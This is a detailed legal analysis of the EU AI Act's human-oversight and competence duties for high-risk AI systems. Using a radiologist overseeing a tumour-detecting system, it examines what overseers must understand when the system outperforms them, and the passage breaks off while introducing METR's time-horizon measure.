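# What the EU AI Act Expects Human Overseers to Know, and Whether They Can Know It When the AI Is Better at the Task

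## The duties, the people they bind and the dates they apply

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Many of its strictest duties concern uses of AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act requires human oversight of those uses, meaning someone must be able to monitor the system while it runs and to overrule or stop it.

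Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for tumours in chest scans and assigns one of its radiologists to oversee it. Biopsies and later follow-up show that the system makes fewer errors than she does, but she must still decide whether to accept each reading. If each reading is a plain yes or no, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and over many disagreements the system is right more often. Always deferring to the system would therefore produce fewer errors than always relying on her own reading. But she would then never catch the system's errors, and catching them is a large part of her job as overseer.

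Her job calls on both task skill, which is her ability to read a scan without the system, and system knowledge, which is her understanding of how often, where and how the system fails. She might know, for example, that its accuracy drops on images from an older scanner in the emergency department, and send those images for a second reading, although she could not beat the system on an ordinary scan. Outperformance means that a system makes fewer errors than its overseers on the same task when judged against an agreed reference. It concerns task skill and does not show how much system knowledge she has or could acquire.

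### Providers, deployers and overseers

The Act assigns duties by role. Article 3 defines the roles, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces it from the official consolidated text. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

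The radiologist is neither. The Act refers to people in her role only as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" (a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company), which this report shortens to "overseers". She is also not an "operator", the Act's collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The duties about her competence therefore fall on others. Her own duties to patients come from medical law and her employment contract.

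One party can hold two roles. A hospital that develops its own scan reader and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, and a radiologist who runs her own practice is both deployer and overseer. A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The original provider must then inform the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty was added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

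A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the list includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under certain conditions, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. Medical devices are in this group. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing on the political agreement behind the Omnibus, reported that they would stay there.

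### From the provider to the person at the screen

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems that can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Oversight is partly a backstop, since the Act mentions in particular the risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

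Under Article 14(3), the provider must identify the oversight measures. It can build measures into the system, such as a display that flags uncertain readings, and can specify others for the deployer to carry out, such as a second human reading of certain scans. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

Article 14(4) then comes to the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

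- (a) to "properly understand" what the system can and cannot do, as far as this is relevant, and to monitor how it runs so that they can spot and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a machine's output;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly, for example with the help of whatever aids to interpretation exist;
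- (d) to leave the system unused in a given case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Point (b) applies especially to systems, such as the scan reader, that give information or recommendations for human decisions. The radiologist has good reason to rely on a system that is usually right, which makes it harder for her to tell when she is over-relying on it.

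Point (a) is worded as a duty on the provider, not as a duty on the hospital to employ people who understand the system. The sentence governs how a system is supplied to the deployer, which the provider controls. The layout of the Act supports this reading. Article 14 is among the requirements for high-risk systems, which Article 16 obliges providers to meet, while the deployer's obligations come later, in Article 26. The provider's duty is to enable overseers to understand the system. Whatever proper understanding turns out to require, a provider could therefore satisfy point (a) even if a particular radiologist never read the manual.

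The hospital's own duty is in Article 26(2). The European Commission's *Article 26* says deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Suppose the scan reader does badly on images from older scanners. If the provider knew this and left it out of the documentation, the failure would be the provider's. If the documentation includes the warning, but the hospital assigns a junior doctor who has had no time to study it, or who is not allowed to overrule the system without a superior's signature, the hospital may be in breach of Article 26(2). Breaching either duty can lead to a fine.

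The Act defines neither "competence" nor "human oversight", and Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence without stating what it must be necessary for. The natural reading, based on Article 14, is that overseers need enough competence to carry out the provider's oversight measures and to use the five abilities. Neither article compares the overseer's accuracy with the system's. The text alone does not settle whether the necessary competence is task skill, knowledge of the system or a mix of the two.

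Deployers must also use the system and monitor its operation according to the instructions for use, in which the provider explains matters such as the system's purpose and proper use. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. If a deployer has reason to consider that even use according to the instructions may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. In a hospital, the radiologist may well be the first person able to notice such a risk, so this duty also depends partly on what she knows. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law, but they must still assign competent overseers under Article 26(2).

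Article 14 itself sets conditions for the people doing the checking in one case, remote biometric identification, which includes identifying people at a distance by their faces. Article 14(5) requires measures to ensure that the deployer acts on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

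### Capable systems outside the high-risk categories

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely than the oversight rules. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to gain awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Providers and deployers of AI systems in any risk class must take measures to support the literacy of their staff and of others who operate or use the systems on their behalf, though they need not guarantee any individual's level. The hospital owes this duty for the radiologist and also for a secretary who drafts letters with a chatbot.

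A system's capability does not affect whether it is high-risk. A company may use an AI system to write ordinary business software, and the system may program better than anyone who reviews its code. If that use is not listed in Annex III and the system is not part of a regulated product, Article 4 still requires the company to support its reviewers' general AI literacy. But the oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply, so they do not require the provider to enable the reviewers to understand the system's limits, or the company to choose reviewers who are competent to oversee it.

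The Act does use capability to classify general-purpose AI models, with a category for those that have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The resulting duties concern systemic risks and fall on the model's provider, and they do not require a customer to appoint a competent overseer.

A single hospital can use some AI systems that fall under the high-risk rules and others that don't. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely for service efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that only fills gaps in the hospital's appointment calendar would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it is much better at scheduling than the staff.

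### Dates of application

As of October 2026 the literacy duty applies and the high-risk duties do not.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems within the Act's scope | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 | Providers | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
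| Article 26(2) | Deployers | High-risk systems | The same two dates |

Article 4 has had its present wording only since 27 July 2026, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In its recitals, the European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

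The Omnibus changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their wording. Its list of amendments in the Official Journal skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and Article 26(2) is unchanged in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The change to Article 96 may matter later, because the amended article includes Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15 among the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

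Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals apply this exemption to a system's type and model, not to each copy. A private clinic could therefore buy an AI system that reads scans in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26(2), provided that the first unit of the same model was lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028 and the design has stayed the same. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, but the Act's definitions do not settle whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

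The radiologist's case is also less certain than the table suggests. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI systems under the medical device rules, in line with the Omnibus. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt acts specifying where, for regulated products, sector laws that protect people at least as well may apply instead of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the provider's duty to enable overseers could move partly into device law while the hospital's duty to assign competent ones stayed in the AI Act.

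A proposed reform of device law, not yet adopted, could go further. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 that would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a handful of the Act's provisions apply directly, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The European Parliament's public health committee has since backed removing requirements that the AI Act and device law duplicate, and has asked for tailored rules on AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to the Romanian news report Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

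The same move has already been made for machinery, and it suggests what could be lost. The recitals to the Omnibus direct the Commission to write the relevant high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law by 2 August 2028, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over.

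## What Article 14(4)(a) asks an overseer to understand

Under Article 14(4)(a), the radiologist must be able to understand the scan reader and monitor it. The Act defines none of the words that set this standard. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still difficult to say when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. However, the provision's wording, its drafting history and the neighbouring provisions rule out some answers.

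### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The overseer must "properly understand" the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", so she has to understand the scan reader, not tumours. Capacities and limitations are facts about what a system achieves. She could therefore know that the scan reader misses small tumours near the heart without knowing how its software arrives at a reading. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) likewise holds that overseers need to understand a system's limitations, but not necessarily every detail of the system.

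Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, seems to expect more. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) starts from the premise that people must understand how a system works to monitor it, and recommends designs that let them interpret its reasoning. Such explanations may well help an overseer, but point (a) does not mention reasoning or mechanisms, and point (c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example.

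The "relevant" capacities and limitations are probably those that affect the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights named in Article 14(2). A tendency to miss tumours on images from older scanners is relevant, while the number of scans the system can process in an hour usually isn't. Capacities matter as well as limitations because an overseer who overrules a correct reading can also harm a patient. If the system outperforms the radiologist overseeing it, she must know that to properly understand its relevant capacities.

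The overseer must also be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation. She can do some of this without re-reading any scans. If she knows that the system normally flags four scans in a hundred, and it starts to flag nine after a software update, she can tell that something has changed, even if she cannot tell which of the extra flags are wrong.

The purposes of monitoring include "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". In ordinary usage, an anomaly is a departure from a pattern, a dysfunction is a fault, and unexpected performance differs from what users had reason to expect, so all three presuppose a baseline. The list does not mention individual errors. If the provider has declared that the system misses three tumours in a hundred, a single missed tumour may be neither an anomaly nor a dysfunction, since the system is performing as described.

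Point (a) alone therefore does not clearly require the radiologist to be able to catch that miss. Its examples all concern a system that has stopped behaving as it should, and an overseer can notice that with less task skill than she would need to correct a single reading. "Addressing" these problems also requires some practical knowledge, such as whom to tell and what to use instead. Point (a) might still cover single errors, because the word "including" shows that the list is not exhaustive, and the aim of minimising risk is a reason to catch errors wherever possible.

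The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five points of Article 14(4). Sterz and colleagues infer that not every high-risk system will need every measure in full, which gives providers flexibility but also legal uncertainty. A provider might argue that overseers of a very accurate system need to understand less because it poses less risk. This is partly right if errors are rare, but a rare error can still be severe, and people may find it harder to stay alert for one. AESIA suggests that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more verification and governance it needs. The qualifier also cannot remove the requirement entirely, because Article 14(1) still requires effective oversight.

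### From "fully" to "properly"

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal would have required overseers to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a system. Taken literally, this was probably impossible, since even the developers of a complex machine-learning system cannot list everything it will get wrong.

In practice, people could read Article 14(4)(a) more modestly. Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* applied the 2021 wording to a system for identifying students in Helsinki who might need extra support. Engineers would describe what the system could and could not do, including the limits of its data. Teachers would learn what outputs to expect, how to detect unexpected behaviour, whom to tell and which non-AI systems to fall back on. Under this oversight model, teachers would not need to be better than the system at predicting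 which students would struggle.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped "fully" in its position of December 2022 without replacing it. The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, used "be aware of and sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The final phrase emerged from negotiations between the institutions and already appears in the draft agreement in Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document of 24 November 2023 that sets the positions side by side. It takes "relevant" from Parliament's text and adds "properly", which was in neither institution's position.

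| Text | Standard of understanding | What the overseer must understand | Purpose of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "fully understand" | "the capacities and limitations" | Signs of problems can be detected and addressed "as soon as possible" |
| Council, December 2022 | "understand" | "the capacities and limitations" | Not stated |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "be aware of and sufficiently understand" | "the relevant capacities and limitations" | As in the Commission's proposal |
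| Adopted Act, 2024 | "properly understand" | "the relevant capacities and limitations" | "including in view of detecting and addressing" problems |

Dropping "fully" probably mattered most, because no overseer could have met that standard. "Sufficiently" would have explicitly tied the requirement to a purpose, since the overseer would have to understand enough to do her job. "Properly" sounds somewhat more demanding and suggests that her understanding must also be correct. The practical difference between the two is probably small, since it is hard to say what proper understanding is without asking what it is for. "Relevant" narrowed what she must understand, so she can now be ignorant of much about a system as long as her ignorance does not affect the risks she is there to reduce.

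The rest of the sentence also moved away from guaranteeing a result. The 2021 proposal required that the overseer be able to monitor the system so that signs of problems could be found and dealt with quickly. The adopted text makes finding and dealing with problems an aim of monitoring and does not mention speed. The opening words of Article 14(4) also changed, from requiring the oversight measures to enable the overseer to requiring the provider to supply the system in a way that enables her. This ties the duty more closely to what the provider controls.

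Parliament also proposed an amendment relevant to systems that outperform their overseers. It would have let overseers intervene in a system or stop it "except if the human interference increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Council of the European Union's document still carried a similar sentence beside the draft agreement, but the adopted Article 14 has no such exception. Overseers can therefore stop a system even when doing so would make results worse, though the adopted text does not specify when they should.

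Another of Parliament's amendments, to Article 13, described what it would mean for the user (now called the deployer) to understand a system. The user would generally know how the system worked and what data it processed, and could explain its decisions to the people affected. This would have required some knowledge of the system's workings, but not skill at its task. The adopted Act does not include this description.

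### Three readings of the competence presumed

These rules presume that the overseer is competent, which could mean at least three things. A parity reading requires her to be at least as good at the task as the system. A system-knowledge reading requires her to know how the system fails. A procedural reading requires only that she have suitable training, the authority to act and a procedure to follow.

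The text of point (a) gives little support for requiring parity, since it concerns the radiologist's knowledge of the system and not her own accuracy. The argument for parity comes from the purpose of oversight. If she reads scans less accurately than the system does, rereading a scan is a poor way to check its answer, and an overseer who cannot find errors will do little to reduce risk.

Parity would also fit badly with Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Suppose an update halves the scan reader's errors, and it now outperforms every radiologist in the hospital. On the parity reading, the hospital would no longer have anyone competent to oversee the system, although its patients would be safer. The two-person rule for biometric identification is also evidence against parity. Lawmakers adopted it because of the consequences of false matches, but they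 did not require either person to be better than the system at recognising faces.

The system-knowledge reading fits the wording of point (a) best. AESIA takes a similar approach, grouping points (a) and (c) under understanding the system, and points (b), (d) and (e) under the overseers' autonomy over it. Recital 91 also offers some support, although recitals only help to interpret the Act and do not create duties. It says that overseers should have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", which a person can have without being able to read a scan. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar view from AI governance specialists, who said that overseers need enough literacy, training and authority to understand when something might be wrong with a system.

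A weakness of this reading is that unexpected performance is, almost by definition, missing from the instructions for use, so an overseer who knows only the documented failures may not recognise a new one. A radiologist who knows that a system misses three tumours in a hundred also cannot tell from that rate whether it has missed one on the scan in front of her.

The procedural reading draws on Recital 73, which, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority to carry out that role". Article 26(2) uses nearly the same words and adds "support". A hospital might like this reading because it can easily document a training course and a rule about who may overrule the system. But the recital lists competence separately from training, which suggests that attending a course is not enough. Point (a) also requires the provider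 to enable overseers to understand the system, so a procedure they could follow without understanding it would not meet the requirement.

The history of the competence requirement is consistent with a focus on the overseer's role rather than professional rank. As Sterz and colleagues note, the 2021 proposal mentioned overseers' competence only in a recital, and both the Council and Parliament moved it into the binding articles. According to eucrim's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, Parliament wanted overseers to be "competent, properly qualified and trained". Article 26(2) does not include the word "qualified", which might have implied a formal qualification in the field, such as a specialist licence in radiology. Medical law may still require such a qualification.

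Recital 73 also gained a sentence during the negotiations, which says that systems should include mechanisms, as appropriate, to guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. The earlier versions in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, where the recital was numbered 48, lack it. This guidance would be less important if overseers could always tell from their own skill at the task that an output was wrong.

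Point (a) seems to presume knowledge of the system. Training is one way to produce that knowledge, and authority allows the overseer to act on it. But point (a) covers only one of the five abilities in Article 14(4), and a reading that fits it may not be enough for the others.

### Where interpreting and overriding need task skill

Point (c) requires the provider to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, which depends partly on knowledge of the system. If the scan reader gives an image a score of 0.8, the radiologist needs to know whether 80% of images with that score show a tumour or whether the score only ranks images by how likely they are to show one. She can learn that from the provider.

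Now suppose the system also marks the area of the image that most influenced its score. To use this, she needs enough task skill to recognise whether the area contains a suspicious growth, a normal blood vessel or an old scar. How much task skill an overseer needs depends on the form of the output. In the Helsinki example, the Berkman Klein Center recommended converting psychometric results into plain language that people with no technical background could understand immediately. Teachers would still need to know what support to offer a student the system identified as at risk. A provider can design outputs that take less skill to interpret, but it may not be able to remove the need for skill entirely.

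Point (d) is harder to satisfy with system knowledge alone, because it concerns decisions "in any particular situation". But the actions it covers do not all need the same skill. The radiologist needs only system knowledge to decide not to use the system on images from an older scanner.

But once she sets the output aside, someone still has to read the scan. That person needs enough skill to read it acceptably, though not necessarily as much as the system shows on ordinary scans. If the system's accuracy has fallen sharply on these images, a competent radiologist may read them better than the system does, even though it outperforms her overall.

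It is more difficult to reverse a reading that seems normal in every other way. Suppose the system reports no tumour on an ordinary image from a new scanner, and the radiologist believes she sees one. Nothing she knows about the system's weaknesses gives her a reason to distrust this reading, so her reason has to come from the image, the patient's history or a further test. She needs task skill to recognise that reason, and if the system is better at reading such images, her impression is weak evidence that it has made a mistake.

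Point (d) requires that overseers can decide to overrule the system, but not that their decisions be right more often than the system's. An overseer with no task skill could press the override button, but this would hardly be deciding in any useful sense, and she would be unlikely to make the oversight effective, as Article 14(1) requires. The most plausible reading is that points (c) and (d) presume some task skill, with the amount depending on the use, and that none of the five points presumes skill equal to the system's.

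AESIA's example of why a doctor must supervise an AI system's prescriptions shows how the two kinds of competence combine. A physical fault in an insulin pump produces a false blood measurement, so the system proposes the wrong dose. To catch this error, the doctor would need medical knowledge to notice that the measurement is implausible for the patient, and system knowledge to realise that the system depends on it. The doctor would need both even if the system were better at calculating doses from correct measurements.

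### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not say when oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues, a team from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, define it by its main purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

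- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or an override that everyone ignores, does not count.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control.** She can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can undermine this, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
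- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests. A racist overseer of a university admissions system might use her power to make its results worse.

The conditions come in degrees, and an overseer counts as effective when she meets them well enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough. They also argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to a risk is morally responsible for reducing it. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

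Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions, even though Article 26(2) names it. They explain that a competent person, roughly, knows how to accomplish a task and can do it, so competence largely overlaps with the conditions already on the list. An overseer without it is unlikely to be effective. The task here is oversight, and skill at the system's own task is only one of the things that contribute to doing it well. They say that overseers "may require" some of this domain expertise, and give the example of experienced physicians, who may be better at recognizing when a system's diagnosis is wrong.

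The conditions correspond fairly well to the Act. Points (a) and (c) provide for epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) provide for causal power and self-control. Point (b), which covers awareness of automation bias, relates to epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act because it regulates what people do, not what they want, although its penalties give organisations a reason to comply.

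Outperformance most directly threatens epistemic access. The radiologist ordinarily discovers an error by reading the scan and comparing her answer with the system's. Once the system is more accurate than she is, a disagreement is much weaker evidence that it has erred. She may still have other sources of knowledge, such as the system's known weaknesses, the patient's earlier scans or a fault in the image. A reader of Article 14(4) could easily overlook image faults because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, the provision never mentions understanding a system's input.

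Self-control and intentions are also at risk, but less directly. When a system is reliable, it can be rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues suggest that this could be a failure of self-control or a sign that the overseer's intentions no longer fit her duties. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. If a hospital gives the radiologist twice as many scans to check, for example, she may rely on the system more, and the provider can't prevent that.

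Causal power is the condition least affected when the system is more accurate than the overseer, because the override works just as well. But Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must report every override may hold back if they believe they cannot explain it well. That is harder when the system has the better record, since "I saw something on the scan" is then a weaker explanation.

If the four conditions are right, a radiologist who has no way to tell that a particular reading is wrong is not morally responsible for preventing that risk, even if her hospital has named her as the overseer, because she lacks epistemic access to it. Her legal responsibility is a separate question, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their definition as a model for the law.

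### Authority and competence in data protection law

EU law had a test for human involvement before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions. If an exception is based on the person's consent or a contract, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

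A bank cannot avoid these rules by having an employee sign whatever the system recommends. Guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Berkman Klein Center uses the same criterion to interpret Article 14(4)(d), which it takes from a 2019 article by the legal scholar Maja Brkan.

The two laws use similar terms for different kinds of competence. Under the GDPR test, the reviewer must be competent to change a decision about a person. A loan officer who changes a refusal into an approval has to assess the application, so some task skill seems unavoidable. Article 14(4)(a) concerns understanding the system, and the GDPR test has no explicit counterpart to it. A loan officer could be good at judging applications without knowing which types of borrower the system's predictions are unreliable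 for. She might pass the GDPR test and still lack the understanding that the AI Act presumes. Neither test requires her to predict defaults more accurately than the system.

Parliament proposed an amendment, available on EUR-Lex, that would have brought Article 14(2) closer to the GDPR's wording by referring to decisions "based solely on automated processing" with legal or otherwise significant effects. The adopted Article 14 omits this reference, so high-risk systems require oversight whether or not a human makes the final decision.

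The consequences of a failure also differ, because under the GDPR a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, and the bank needs one of the exceptions to make it lawfully. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A loan officer who knows that the system predicts defaults better than she does has good reason to follow it nearly every time. The more she defers to it, the harder it may become for the bank to show that a human made the decision, even if she has both the authority and the competence to change it.

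## How knowledge of a system's limits reaches the overseer

If Article 14(4)(a) presumes that the radiologist knows the system, she has to get most of that knowledge from tests that the provider ran before selling it. She can't easily work out for herself how often the scan reader misses tumours, because she sees few confirmed results and may wait months for them. Information can get lost when the provider describes the test results in the instructions for use, or when the hospital turns those instructions into rules for its staff.

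### What the provider measures and declares

Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its lifecycle. The Act sets no figure, so the provider has to judge what is appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. "Accuracy" here is broader than the statistical measure, which is the share of correct answers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's request for technical standards uses the word for a system's ability to perform its intended task.

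They identify four choices behind any accuracy claim: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. All four involve value judgements. One of their examples is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If two in every thousand users have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" would achieve the same score without finding any cancers. Plain accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, which few doctors would accept.

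When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote, no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling explained what level of accuracy is appropriate. They expect the planned European standard to guide how providers select and document metrics, but to leave the difficult value judgements to providers. Two providers of AI systems that read scans could therefore declare figures that a hospital cannot compare. For example, one could declare the share of tumours found and the other the share of all scans read correctly.

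Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the full list, and these items matter most to an overseer:

| Content | Example for the scan reader | When the Act requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Finding tumours in adults' chest scans | Always |
| Accuracy, its metrics, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | Share of tumours found, and a warning about older scanners | Always |
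| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks | Night staff may rely on the system without a radiologist | Always |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | Share of tumours found in patients with lung scarring | "When appropriate" |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information on the training and test data | Minimum image resolution | "When appropriate" |
| Information for interpreting the output | What a score of 0.8 means | "Where applicable" |
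| Human oversight measures | A second reading of certain scans | Always |

The condition on group performance leaves providers some discretion. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the technical documentation that providers keep to demonstrate compliance must state accuracy both overall and for relevant groups. A provider may therefore have an accuracy figure for patients with scarred lungs and still have to decide whether to give it to the hospital. Leaving out a clearly worse result hardly seems appropriate, since the instructions must be complete and mention known circumstances that affect accuracy.

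Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be comprehensible to deployers and does not mention overseers. In a hospital, the first reader may be someone in the purchasing department. For Article 14(4)(a), AESIA's guideline nevertheless recommends no separate measures and refers readers to its advice on Article 13(3)(b), which covers what the instructions must say about the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. This makes sense because the two provisions concern much the same facts, but it works only if the instructions reach the overseer.

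### What an overseer can do with the instructions

Suppose the provider tested the scan reader on 10,000 scans, 200 of which showed a tumour. The provider states in the instructions that the scan reader found 194 of the tumours and wrongly flagged 206 healthy scans. In patients with severe lung scarring, it found only 16 of 20 tumours. The provider also states that it had not tested the scan reader on images from portable scanners.

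The overall figures give the radiologist the baseline she needs for monitoring. The system flagged 400 of the 10,000 scans, or 4%. Slightly under half of those flags were correct, so a flag is a reason for her to look closely and not a diagnosis. Of the 9,600 scans it did not flag, six, or one in 1,600, showed a tumour, but she cannot tell from the figures which ones. The figures may also be wrong for her hospital if its patients differ from the test patients. If tumours are rarer there, for example, a larger share of the flags will be false.

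The provider's choice of metric also affects how much she learns. If the provider had declared only that the system read 97.9% of scans correctly, she would have learned very little, because a system that never flagged anything would have scored 98%.

Patients with scarred lungs had a tenth of the tumours in the test but accounted for four of the six misses, so she can ask for a second reading of their scans even when the system finds nothing. But the sample is small. The system found 16 of these patients' 20 tumours, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94% for the true detection rate, so the weakness could be severe or fairly modest. If the instructions gave only the percentage, she would not know how uncertain it was.

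She has no figure for portable scanners. No test shows whether the system also finds 97% of tumours on those images or does worse. She can read them herself instead of using the system. The hospital could also run the system on old portable images for which it knows the outcome. Until the hospital does that, she has no baseline for monitoring. If the system flags nine in a hundred portable images, it may be malfunctioning, or the patients may be sicker, since hospitals often use portable scanners for people too ill to move.

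The hospital then has to turn these statements into working rules. AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests and to adapt the provider's guidance on governance to their own organisation. The hospital might have someone check the share of flagged scans every week, have a second radiologist read all scans of severely scarred lungs, and prohibit using the system on portable images.

Such rules are easy to follow but can leave out the reasons for them. A radiologist who knows only the rule about severe scarring may not think to ask for a second reading when radiotherapy has left a patient's lungs looking similar. One who knows that the system missed a fifth of the tumours in scarred lungs is more likely to ask.

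The information also gets out of date. In its guidance on transparency, AESIA warns that performance can decline as the incoming data or the system itself changes, which engineers call drift. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, recommends automated tracking of drift, alongside results on reference data, as one way to meet Article 14(4)(a). It adds that overseers must be able to understand this information and act on it. AESIA also proposes a "forced error mode" for testing whether people trust the system too much. The hospital would learn from this whether its radiologists rely too heavily on the scan reader, but it would not discover any new weakness in the scan reader itself.

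### Where testing falls short for the most capable models

The scan reader has one task, and a biopsy can often show whether it was right. Much of the recent evidence that tests are incomplete concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and does not show that typical high-risk products have poor tests.

According to Hogan Lovells, draft Commission guidelines, open for consultation until June 2026, suggest that general-purpose systems may fall under the high-risk rules unless their documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. For example, a bank might assess loan applications with a system built on a frontier model whose developer tested it mainly on programming and mathematics. The bank's loan officers would learn little from good scores on those tests about which applicants the system misjudges.

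Average scores can hide a lot of variation even within one field. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, explains a measure called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

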